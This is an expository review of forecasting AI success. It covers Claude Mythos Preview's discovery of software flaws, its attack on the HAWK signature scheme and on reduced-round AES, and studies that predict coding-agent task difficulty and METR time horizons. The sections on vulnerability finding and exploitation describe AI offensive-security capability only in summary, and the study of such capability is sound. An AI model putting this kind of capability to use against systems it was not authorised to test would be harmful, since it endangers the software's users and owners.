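This is a good reason to expect few new flaws in code that has already had years of testing, but the result applies only to further runs of the same fuzzer. A fuzzer misses flaws that it rarely reaches, and someone reading the source code might see some of those immediately. Past scrutiny should therefore predict failure better when the new searcher works much like the earlier ones. A language model that reads code works differently from a fuzzer, but it may differ less from a human reviewer, or from another language model that has recently searched the same code.

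A new kind of tool does not always change the age of the flaws people find. Modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016, and Alexopoulos and colleagues expected to see a burst of very old flaws found in Linux, followed by a drop in flaw lifetimes, but they saw neither.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. These programs are among the most heavily reviewed that exist. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software.

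Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. Some of the flaws were subtle and had survived many years in heavily tested software. The review distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index combining about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months).

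The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for it that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. Organisations that search their code much harder will find more flaws even with an older model, so the increase does not show how much better Mythos Preview is for a given budget.

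The organisations that used the model mostly praised it, but they are not neutral because they had free access. Mozilla rated it as good as elite security researchers, but said it had not uncovered entirely new classes of flaw. The cloud provider AWS said it had helped strengthen some of the company's best-tested code. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is probably much easier than finding it in a large program, but if AISLE is right, some of these flaws may have survived because nobody had looked in the right place with a capable model.

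Curl, a library for transferring data over the internet, is the most informative case because it is one of the most audited pieces of code and its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, only one of which was real, and that one was of low severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

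Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws and had left Mythos Preview little to find. That fits the expectation that earlier scrutiny matters most when it comes from a similar searcher. But curl had also received an unusual amount of human attention, so it may have had few flaws left for anyone to find, and one project is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

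### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its flaw was in the design itself, whereas software flaws are usually mistakes in how programmers carried out a design. Large quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new schemes that could resist them.

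According to the timeline on their website, *Hawk*, the designers submitted the scheme to NIST in June 2023, and NIST accepted it as one of 40 candidates. NIST kept 14 of them in October 2024 and nine in May 2026. HAWK was the only one in either group based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its security depended on how hard it is to recognise that two differently described lattices have the same shape.

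Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a cryptographic attack. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The researcher had several copies of the model work together and gave them occasional advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work, so a single copy might well have found nothing.

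Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack reduces the work of recovering a secret key for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. For HAWK-1024, the estimate fell from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Both attacks still require far too much computation to carry out. But on HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge, the attack recovered a key in a few hours on a single server.

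Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. By these estimates, the exponents fell by less, 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. The designers say the result roughly halves the block size, which determines how much work the main computation takes.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28, 2026. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and with larger keys it could not compete with other lattice schemes.

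### Could anyone have predicted the HAWK attack?

Anthropic stresses that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. A forecaster who knew only that would probably have bet against a successful attack in 60 hours, but other information was available.

In its second-round report, quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), NIST called HAWK's security assumptions "relatively novel" and said they needed to be better understood. Researchers had already broken one of them in 2024 by finding a symmetry that defeated it as first stated, and the designers amended the definition to exclude that symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who knew a different symmetry of a certain kind could halve the scheme's security, measured in bits. The literature thus contained most of an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry.

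In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and Van Gent believes that only one modest step was missing. Ducas adds that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because by then one knows where to go. A person reached similar results later the same week. If that person had not seen the model's attack, the problem was about to be solved anyway, but Leiden University does not say whether they had.

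These judgments came after the attack. Cryptographers normally gain confidence in a scheme when attacks on it fail, and Van Gent and Pulles themselves wrote that their work provided confidence in the amended assumption. NIST's report also noted that the existing techniques appeared not to apply to HAWK. In early 2026, a forecaster could have used the same failed attacks to argue either that HAWK was strong or that it was about to fall.

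NIST's warning about novelty is better evidence because it came before the attack became public. But the warning also covered a second candidate, SQIsign, which was still in the competition in October 2026. Two cases, only one of them a broken scheme so far, are too few to estimate how useful such warnings are.

### Attempts on better-studied ciphers

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 and researchers have scrutinized more than almost any other cipher. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often test their methods on versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a seven-round version of AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack does not work on the full cipher, which has ten rounds. It is impractical even against seven rounds, because the attacker would first have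 to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls this attack a small increment on work from 2013. He notes that nobody can run it, so it is not certain how real the speed-up is. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because anyone can run the code against the weakened version and see whether it recovers the key.

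The AES attempt nearly ended early because experts had already studied the cipher so closely. The model's first runs found nothing, and its closing messages attributed this to the lack of easy flaws in the most-studied block cipher in existence. The researcher told it to look for new ideas and later rejected its suggestion to switch ciphers. The main idea for the attack emerged about three days after work on seven rounds began. The model's forecast that it would find nothing held for the full cipher, but it did improve on the published attacks. If the researcher had accepted the forecast, the search would have stopped, and the lack of a result would have seemed to confirm it.

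The AES and HAWK attacks each cost roughly $100,000. The HAWK attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK-512, a three-year-old scheme, by a factor of about four trillion. The AES attack targeted a weakened version of the cipher and reduced the work by a factor of at most 800. Anthropic also reports early results on several other ciphers.

| Target | What the attack covers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
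| HAWK-512 | Full scheme | From 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | From 2⁸⁶ operations to under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | From 2⁹⁰ decryptions to a practical attack |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster |
| Salsa20, Poseidon, SHA-1 | Not stated | Less than 10 times |

The contrast between HAWK and AES fits the idea that scrutiny reduces the size of later finds without ruling them out. But HAWK is a signature scheme and AES is a cipher. Green explains that a signature scheme needs a neat mathematical structure, which gives an attacker more to work with, while designers deliberately make ciphers like AES messy and hard to untangle. LEA, a cipher for small devices, is a fairer comparison with AES because it also works in rounds, and the model made much more progress on LEA than on AES. However, the LEA results are preliminary,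 and Anthropic gives no measure of how much each cipher has been studied.

### Weak predictor or selected successes?

One explanation for the 2026 finds is that earlier review was weaker evidence of security than people assumed, because experts are few and their time is limited. Green argues that too few people have worked even on older problems such as RSA, a widely used encryption method, to be certain that no good attacks remain. He also notes that the attack on HAWK used no fundamentally new mathematics. It applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which is the kind of work Gowers expects language models to do well. If reviewers miss flaws mostly because they lack time, a system that can work around the clock will find flaws in code and ciphers that experts have already reviewed.

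The other explanation is that the reported flaws are a selected sample. Anthropic says that its attacks on HAWK and AES are the strongest it has found, but it does not list the schemes on which the model found nothing. People also rarely report failed attempts in mathematics, which makes solve rates hard to calculate. Leaving out failures can hide even a strong relationship.

Suppose a company searches 100 heavily reviewed programs and 100 obscure ones, and finds serious flaws in 10 of the first group and 60 of the second. Prior scrutiny would be a good predictor of failure to find a serious flaw, with an AUC of about 0.77. But if the company publicised only the ten flaws in heavily reviewed programs, because those matter most, readers would see only successes and conclude that scrutiny made no difference. Project Glasswing directed its search towards critical software, so many of the finds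 were bound to be in code that people had already reviewed.

A few figures take failures into account. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in "almost every piece of software we pointed it at", but does not say how many pieces it tried or which ones it failed on. If this is accurate, selective reporting can explain only so much of the software results, because there were few failures to leave out. The statement does not cover the attempts on ciphers.

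A tool can find at least one flaw in almost every large program while missing the great majority of flaws. If OpenBSD still had 42 old flaws after Ozment and Schechter's study, a tool with only a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one. Success on almost every program also doesn't rule out a large effect from prior review. Even if reviewers had already removed nine tenths of a program's flaws, a tool could still find one of the few left. Measuring the effect of review would require comparing the number of flaws found per dollar in programs with different amounts of prior review.

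Epoch AI's review gives success rates from only one benchmark that comes close to measuring how often AI finds flaws in code that experts had already reviewed. The benchmark is private to Anthropic and named after OSS-Fuzz, Google's platform for fuzzing open-source software. Mythos Preview triggered a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. Triggering a crash is easier than finding a serious vulnerability, and the review does not say whether Mythos Preview's failures were concentrated in the most heavily tested programs.

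On present evidence, the selection problem is too serious for the list of successes to show that expert scrutiny is a weak predictor of difficulty. Comparisons between targets are more useful, and they weakly suggest that scrutiny does predict difficulty. Mythos Preview found little in curl and improved only slightly on the best attack on weakened AES, but it did far more damage to HAWK, which was newer and rested on less familiar assumptions. A forecaster could reasonably expect some finds even in older, better-studied targets, but smaller ones.

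Neither Anthropic's account nor Epoch AI's review relates the flaws Mythos Preview found to complexity, code churn or past defects, the features earlier researchers used to predict which files were vulnerable. It is therefore unclear from these sources whether the flaws were in files those predictions would have flagged or in simpler, less frequently changed files that human reviewers neglected. Firefox would be a good place to check, since researchers have already measured these features there and Mozilla has searched its code with Mythos Preview. A fair test would need to include files in which the model found nothing, and to record how much computing power it spent on each file.

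## Predicting which coding tasks AI agents will fail

Coding benchmarks provide some of the largest records of which tasks AI systems solve and which they fail. Developers run their agents on the same few hundred or few thousand tasks and publish the result for each one. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. In SWE-bench, the best-known family of these benchmarks, each task comes from a problem reported in an open-source project. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its changes make a set of tests pass.

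Programmers fixed all of these problems before the benchmark existed, and each task comes with their fix as a reference solution. Apart from some faulty tasks, every task can be solved, and agents succeed in roughly half of their attempts. Predictors can also use the reference solution, which an open problem does not have. For these reasons, the predictors' accuracy does not carry over to open problems, but the comparison between sources of information may. If a task's description hardly helps a forecaster who has thousands of past results to learn from, it will probably not help much on open problems, where there are few successes to learn from.

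### Estimating difficulty from the task itself

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) predicted task difficulty on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers have checked, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks from a wider range of projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers command-line work. In GSO, the agent has to speed up a program, and it succeeds only if it achieves at least 95% of an expert's speed-up.

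They first fitted the item response formula to published results to estimate each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rate every task on fixed scales. On the scale for specialised knowledge, for example, 1 means an obvious fix that anyone could make and 5 means the fix needs obscure or highly specialised knowledge. Other scales cover how precisely the report describes the error, how hard the cause would be to trace, and whether the text hints at a solution. Another model, GPT-5.4, explored the code and rated features such as how widely the fix was likely to be spread. Each predictor used 15 ratings.

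As an alternative to ratings, Ge and colleagues tried embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. They gave an open model the task and its solution, followed by a question about how difficult the task was for a coding agent, and recorded the model's internal state just before it would have answered. With embeddings, nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

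Ridge regression then turned the ratings or the embedding into a prediction:

predicted difficulty = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here the f's are the features and the w's are their weights. The method chooses weights that bring the predictions close to the fitted difficulties. It also penalizes large weights, which makes it less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. To test the predictor, Ge and colleagues fitted it on four fifths of a benchmark's tasks and predicted the remaining fifth, then repeated this for the other fifths. An agent's ability minus the predicted difficulty gives its chance of success on a task that no agent has tried.

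The table shows the AUC with judge ratings as the judge gets more information. The top row uses only each agent's average success rate. The bottom row uses difficulties fitted to all the results, including the results to be predicted, so its AUC is an upper limit.

| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the task | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
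| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository (the project's code) | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Upper limit | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

Without the reference solution, the ratings reach 0.833, 0.748, 0.728 and 0.797. Adding the solution raises these figures by 0.012, 0.002, 0.046 and 0.002. By Ge and colleagues' own figures, the solution gives the largest gain only on GSO, although they write that it does so on three of the four benchmarks. The gain may be larger on GSO because its pass mark depends on how much faster the expert made the program, which the solution helps to reveal.

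The row without the solution still includes the tests, many of which programmers wrote to check the repair. A forecaster looking at an unrepaired bug would not have those tests. (Some open problems do come with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions, which a forecaster could fairly use.) For most purposes, the fairest row is therefore the one with only the problem statement and the repository. This information closes about a third of the gap between knowing nothing about the task and the upper limit on three of the benchmarks, but none of it on GSO.

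Even that may be too favourable. The SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the judge may have memorised some of the fixes from its training data, which could not happen with an open problem. For Terminal-Bench, the judge's prompt also included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard, which may help explain why the problem statement does nearly as well there as all the information together.

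Embeddings depended more on the solution. With only the problem statement, they scored 0.755 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.695 on GSO, which is below the baseline. Adding the solution raised the scores to 0.824 and 0.756.

### Why a high AUC can mean little

A predictor that knows nothing about the task can score about 0.7 because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Krsteski and Meyer derive this from the definition of AUC. Take a random successful attempt by agent A and a random failed attempt by agent B. The predictor ranks them correctly if ability minus predicted difficulty is higher for A's attempt, so

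AUC = P(ability of A − ability of B > predicted difficulty of A's task − predicted difficulty of B's task)

If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and the AUC is the chance that the successful agent is the stronger of the two. In Krsteski and Meyer's data, that chance was 0.715.

The true fitted difficulties had an AUC of 0.937 on the same data. When Krsteski and Meyer shuffled these difficulties randomly among the tasks, their rank correlation with the real values was about zero. The AUC was still 0.610, because the agents differed enough in ability to make some outcomes predictable without accurate difficulties.

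An AUC in this setting is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline from the same data. Ge and colleagues report one, and their ratings beat it on all four benchmarks when the judge has full information, so the ratings capture something about the tasks. Their AUC of 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified should be compared with the baseline of 0.72 rather than the 0.5 expected from chance.

### Token entropy

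Krsteski and Meyer then measured how well several kinds of features rank the tasks within a benchmark by difficulty. They used no reference solutions, so the features would also be available for an unsolved problem. One of them, token entropy, measures how uncertain a language model is about what comes next in a text.

To compute it, they first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning about a task from its description. A smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, then read this reasoning and, at each position, assigned a probability p to each possible next token. The entropy at that position is

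H = −Σ p log p

The entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 4.6 if a hundred are. Averaging it over the text gives one number per task. Krsteski and Meyer also recorded how much the entropy varied and whether it rose or fell over the text, because a single unexpected condition late in a task can make the task hard without changing the average much. These additions improved the predictions on familiar benchmarks.

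| Features | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Token entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy was the best single kind of feature, but all the correlations were low. On unseen benchmarks, it predicted only slightly better than description length did. The combined predictor used entropy from five models, how much those models disagreed, embeddings, and facts about the benchmark and task format.

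The embeddings did much worse here than in Ge and colleagues' study, but the results are hard to compare because Ge and colleagues used a much larger model, included the reference solution and measured success by AUC. Krsteski and Meyer note that a stronger embedding model might change their result.

### Benchmarks the predictor has not seen

A list of open problems that no AI system has tried is more like a new benchmark than like extra tasks for an old one. Ge and colleagues tested how well their predictor handles a new benchmark by fitting it on three benchmarks and applying it to a fourth. Predictions from judge ratings reached an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with baselines of 0.571 and 0.637 and upper limits of about 0.91. They call these predictions a coarse first estimate, and the predictions used features of the reference solution, which an open problem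 doesn't have.

Krsteski and Meyer's predictor was also less accurate on benchmarks it had not seen. One version correctly picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time if it had seen other tasks from that benchmark and 60% of the time if it had not, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results varied so much between the unseen benchmarks that the predictor was probably useless on some of them.

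Replacing ridge regression with a random forest, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees, raised the rank correlation on familiar benchmarks from 0.454 to 0.475 but lowered it on unseen ones from 0.277 to 0.130. Measuring entropy with more models also helped on familiar benchmarks but not reliably on unseen ones. Krsteski and Meyer suspect that the predictors pick up the phrasing and formatting of particular benchmarks. A forecaster who trains a predictor on coding tasks and applies it to open conjectures, for example, should expect accuracy to drop at least as much.

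Faulty tasks also get a high fitted difficulty, so these predictors don't learn only difficulty in the ordinary sense. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents often failed and, according to Krsteski and Meyer, found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

Krsteski and Meyer suggest using the gap between predicted and observed difficulty to find such tasks. One task that the auditors had flagged for missing information was predicted to be of average difficulty, but it was 1.46 standard deviations harder than average, and agents solved it in only 9% of attempts. Another task, where the auditors had found signs that models knew the answer from training, was easier than predicted. These two examples were selected, so they are not a test of the method. The method also needs a record of attempts, so forecasters cannot use it to tell beforehand that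 an open problem is impossible.

### The size and shape of the repair

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) used features that an ordinary program can count, with no language model as judge. Their dataset had 45,769 tasks from 1,553 mostly Python projects. A single agent, the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B in a scaffold called OpenHands, had attempted each task 4.8 times on average. Because there was only one agent, differences in ability between agents cannot inflate the AUC.

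Of the 54 features, 13 describe the reference patch (the lines that the repair adds, removes or changes), 14 describe the repository, and 27 describe the wording of the prompt, such as its length and the number of pronouns per sentence. The prediction target was whether the agent solved the task at least once.

| Features | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Repository and prompt | 0.839 |
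| Patch | 0.846 |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 |
| All | 0.863 |

The three most influential features were the number of lines the patch deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the average distance between those places. Higher values of each made failure more likely. Prompt features had little influence overall, but they mattered more for tasks where the other features pointed to neither success nor failure.

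None of the 13 patch features exists until somebody has written a repair. Al-Haque and Johnson present their method as a way to estimate difficulty in advance, which it is for benchmark builders who have the solutions, but someone with an unrepaired bug can use only the repository and the prompt.

Without the patch features, the AUC falls only from 0.863 to 0.839, but the 0.839 may partly reflect which project each task came from. Al-Haque and Johnson split the tasks between training and test data at random, with about 29 tasks per project, so tasks from the same project could appear in both. These tasks have similar file counts and folder structures, which a model could use to identify the project. It could then learn that the agent does badly on that project without learning why, much as predicting a benchmark's average difficulty raises the AUC without separating the tasks inside it. The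 tasks also came from two collections, and the same features might reveal which one a task belonged to. Testing on projects absent from the training data would show how much of the 0.839 depends on identifying the project.

Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, provide some evidence that it would drop. They divided 2,594 tasks from SWE-bench and a newer offshoot, SWE-bench-Live, into four groups and defined a task's difficulty as the share of agents that failed it. They then predicted the difficulty of the tasks in each group using a model with 151 features, trained on the other three. The rank correlation with observed difficulty ranged from 0.476 to 0.621 and was lowest for the newer tasks. These correlations are much higher than Krsteski and Meyer's for unseen benchmarks, but the predictor had access to the solutions and tests, and three of the four groups came from the same 12 projects.

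Lee and colleagues also measured how the contribution of each type of feature correlated with difficulty.

| Type of feature | Rank correlation with difficulty | Available before a repair exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and structure of the patch | 0.412 | No |
| Gap between the report and the solution | 0.347 | No |
| Tests | 0.338 | Mostly not |
| Clues to where the fix belongs | 0.255 | Partly |
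| Text of the report | 0.052 | Yes |
| Repository structure and history | 0.030 | Mostly |

The features a forecaster could use beforehand rank lowest. Each figure comes from a model that also had all the other features, so the report's text might do somewhat better on its own. But a correlation of 0.030 for the repository is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.839 unless much of the AUC comes from differences between projects or collections. The repository features include how often and how recently programmers changed the code. Similar history helped to predict which Firefox files had vulnerabilities, but it seems more useful for locating flaws than for predicting whether an agent can repair them.

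*Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in controlled tasks, the number of edits alone was a poor guide to difficulty, and that understanding the code mattered more. For example, agents had trouble comparing programs with renamed variables. Large reference patches may predict failure mainly because they tend to occur in code that is hard to understand. If so, a measure of how understandable the code is could help predict failure before a repair exists, but the large predictive studies have not tested one directly.

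### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

An agent may fail because the task is too hard for it or because that run went badly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by studying agents that had tried the same task several times.

They illustrate the problem with two tasks from Django, a tool for building websites. One agent tried each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easier task a 10% chance of failure and every run of the harder task a 90% chance. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run.

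| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 81 | 81 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easier task | Harder task | 1 | 0 |

The AUC is 0.90 overall, but among runs of the same task it is exactly 0.5, so the predictor does no better than chance at identifying which of those runs will fail. With only two tasks, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same task. In the large datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, fewer than 0.07% of pairs did, so the AUC over all runs almost entirely reflects differences between tasks and models. A predictor that used only how often a model had failed each task reached an AUC of up to 0.945 on one set of coding runs.

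*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 147,002 runs with four combinations of model and scaffold and found that repeated attempts at a task mostly had the same outcome. For one of the combinations, using half of the attempts at each task to predict the other half gave an AUC of 0.97. This is a serious problem for software that watches an agent at work and tries to stop runs that are about to fail. It is more encouraging for someone deciding which problems to attempt, because it means that tasks differ consistently in difficulty.

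Tasks that are hard for one agent also tend to be hard for others. Lee and colleagues compared the agents that developers submitted to SWE-bench Verified in the earlier and later halves of its history. The later agents solved more tasks, but the order of difficulty was almost identical for the two groups (a rank correlation of 0.921). Changing the scaffold changes this order more. Srinivasan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.67 between one model's success rates in two different scaffolds.

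So there is much to predict, but a task's description captures little of it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.616 from the report's text and the project's name, on the same 67,074 runs for which past attempts gave 0.97. Srinivasan and colleagues tested on projects the predictor had not seen, and got 0.56 to 0.57 from simple counts, such as the report's length, and 0.62 from an embedding of its text. All of these runs came from a single agent, so differences in ability between agents could not raise the scores as they do in Ge and colleagues' data. A capable judge model might do better than these simple features, but Ge and colleagues did not report how well their judge's ratings predict results for one agent at a time.

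Chance still affects results on individual tasks. When two models each tried 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times, one had both successes and failures on 40.6% of the tasks and the other on 34.8%. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each of a set of tasks on any independent attempt, about 35% of them would look unsolvable after ten attempts, and 90% would after one.

There is little evidence so far that the early part of a run predicts whether it will succeed. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared the first 20,000 tokens of runs on the same task, neither counts of the agent's actions nor a trained language model distinguished eventual successes from failures (AUC about 0.50). By that point, 88% of the runs in their main dataset had already tried to run tests. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55 for most early predictors. Predictors worked better later in a run and worse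 for more capable models.

The two kinds of prediction also differ in how much computing they save. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs of one model under a limit of two million tokens. Trying 500 tasks in rotation solved 53 on average. Starting with the tasks that had the highest success rate per token, based on another model's success rates, solved about 167, close to the 173 solved by a policy that used the model's own success rates. Both of the better policies also required knowing each task's average token use in advance. On the second model, stopping runs that looked bad after five turns did no better than working in rotation. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise found that letting a run finish beat stopping and restarting it in 216 of the 224 settings they tried.

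Choosing the right tasks therefore matters far more for coding agents than knowing when to give up on one. But the ranking that tripled the number of solved tasks was based on another model's successes on those same tasks, so the same method can't rank problems that no model has solved.

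## Human time estimates and expert judgment on research tasks

Research tasks rarely have thousands of past results to learn from, as coding benchmarks do, so forecasters often ask how long the work would take a skilled person or what experts expect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its best-known measurements on how long tasks take people.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

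Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest takes about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. (The geometric mean is an average that one very slow attempt distorts less.) Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

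P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task. Each agent has two fitted parameters, h and β. The parameter h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty, so a forecaster can apply it to a task that no AI has tried.

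The formula implies that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^β, where h is the agent's 50% horizon and t is the time the task takes a human. Kwa and colleagues found that agents reached 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. A factor of five gives a β of about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour one.

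### How much human time explains

The logarithm of the time humans take on a task explained about 80% of the variation in how often models succeeded across tasks. That looks far better than any prediction of coding agents' success from task descriptions, but success was easier to predict in this data. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 100,000, and picking a file is obviously easier for an agent than a day of programming. Kwa and colleagues also averaged success over all the models, which removes noise.

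Over a narrower range, human time can explain very little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that people spend much of a short task on overheads. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time on many tasks of five to 15 minutes.

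Tasks that take humans equally long also differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A prediction based on human time alone would have put its success rate near 50% on all of them. Tasks that are unusually hard for one model given their length tend to be hard for other models too, so much of this spread reflects differences in difficulty that human time misses.

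### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues scored all but the shortest tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which describe how real work differs from tidy benchmark tasks. The factors include novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

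Feedback seemed to matter especially. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while keeping tests of it to a minimum, and agents often could not tell whether their answer was right.

A forecaster can judge most of these factors before anyone has solved a task, so messiness is a fair feature to use in predicting difficulty. Open problems in mathematics are less messy in one respect, because Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't detect that a half-finished approach will lead nowhere.

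More recent models still have trouble with messy work. On an open-ended research task in June 2026, METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. METR's November tests included work that depends on judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In those tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

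### From minutes to a working week

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models had much longer horizons. The two figures for Claude Opus come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
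| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) |

The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. By May, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability.

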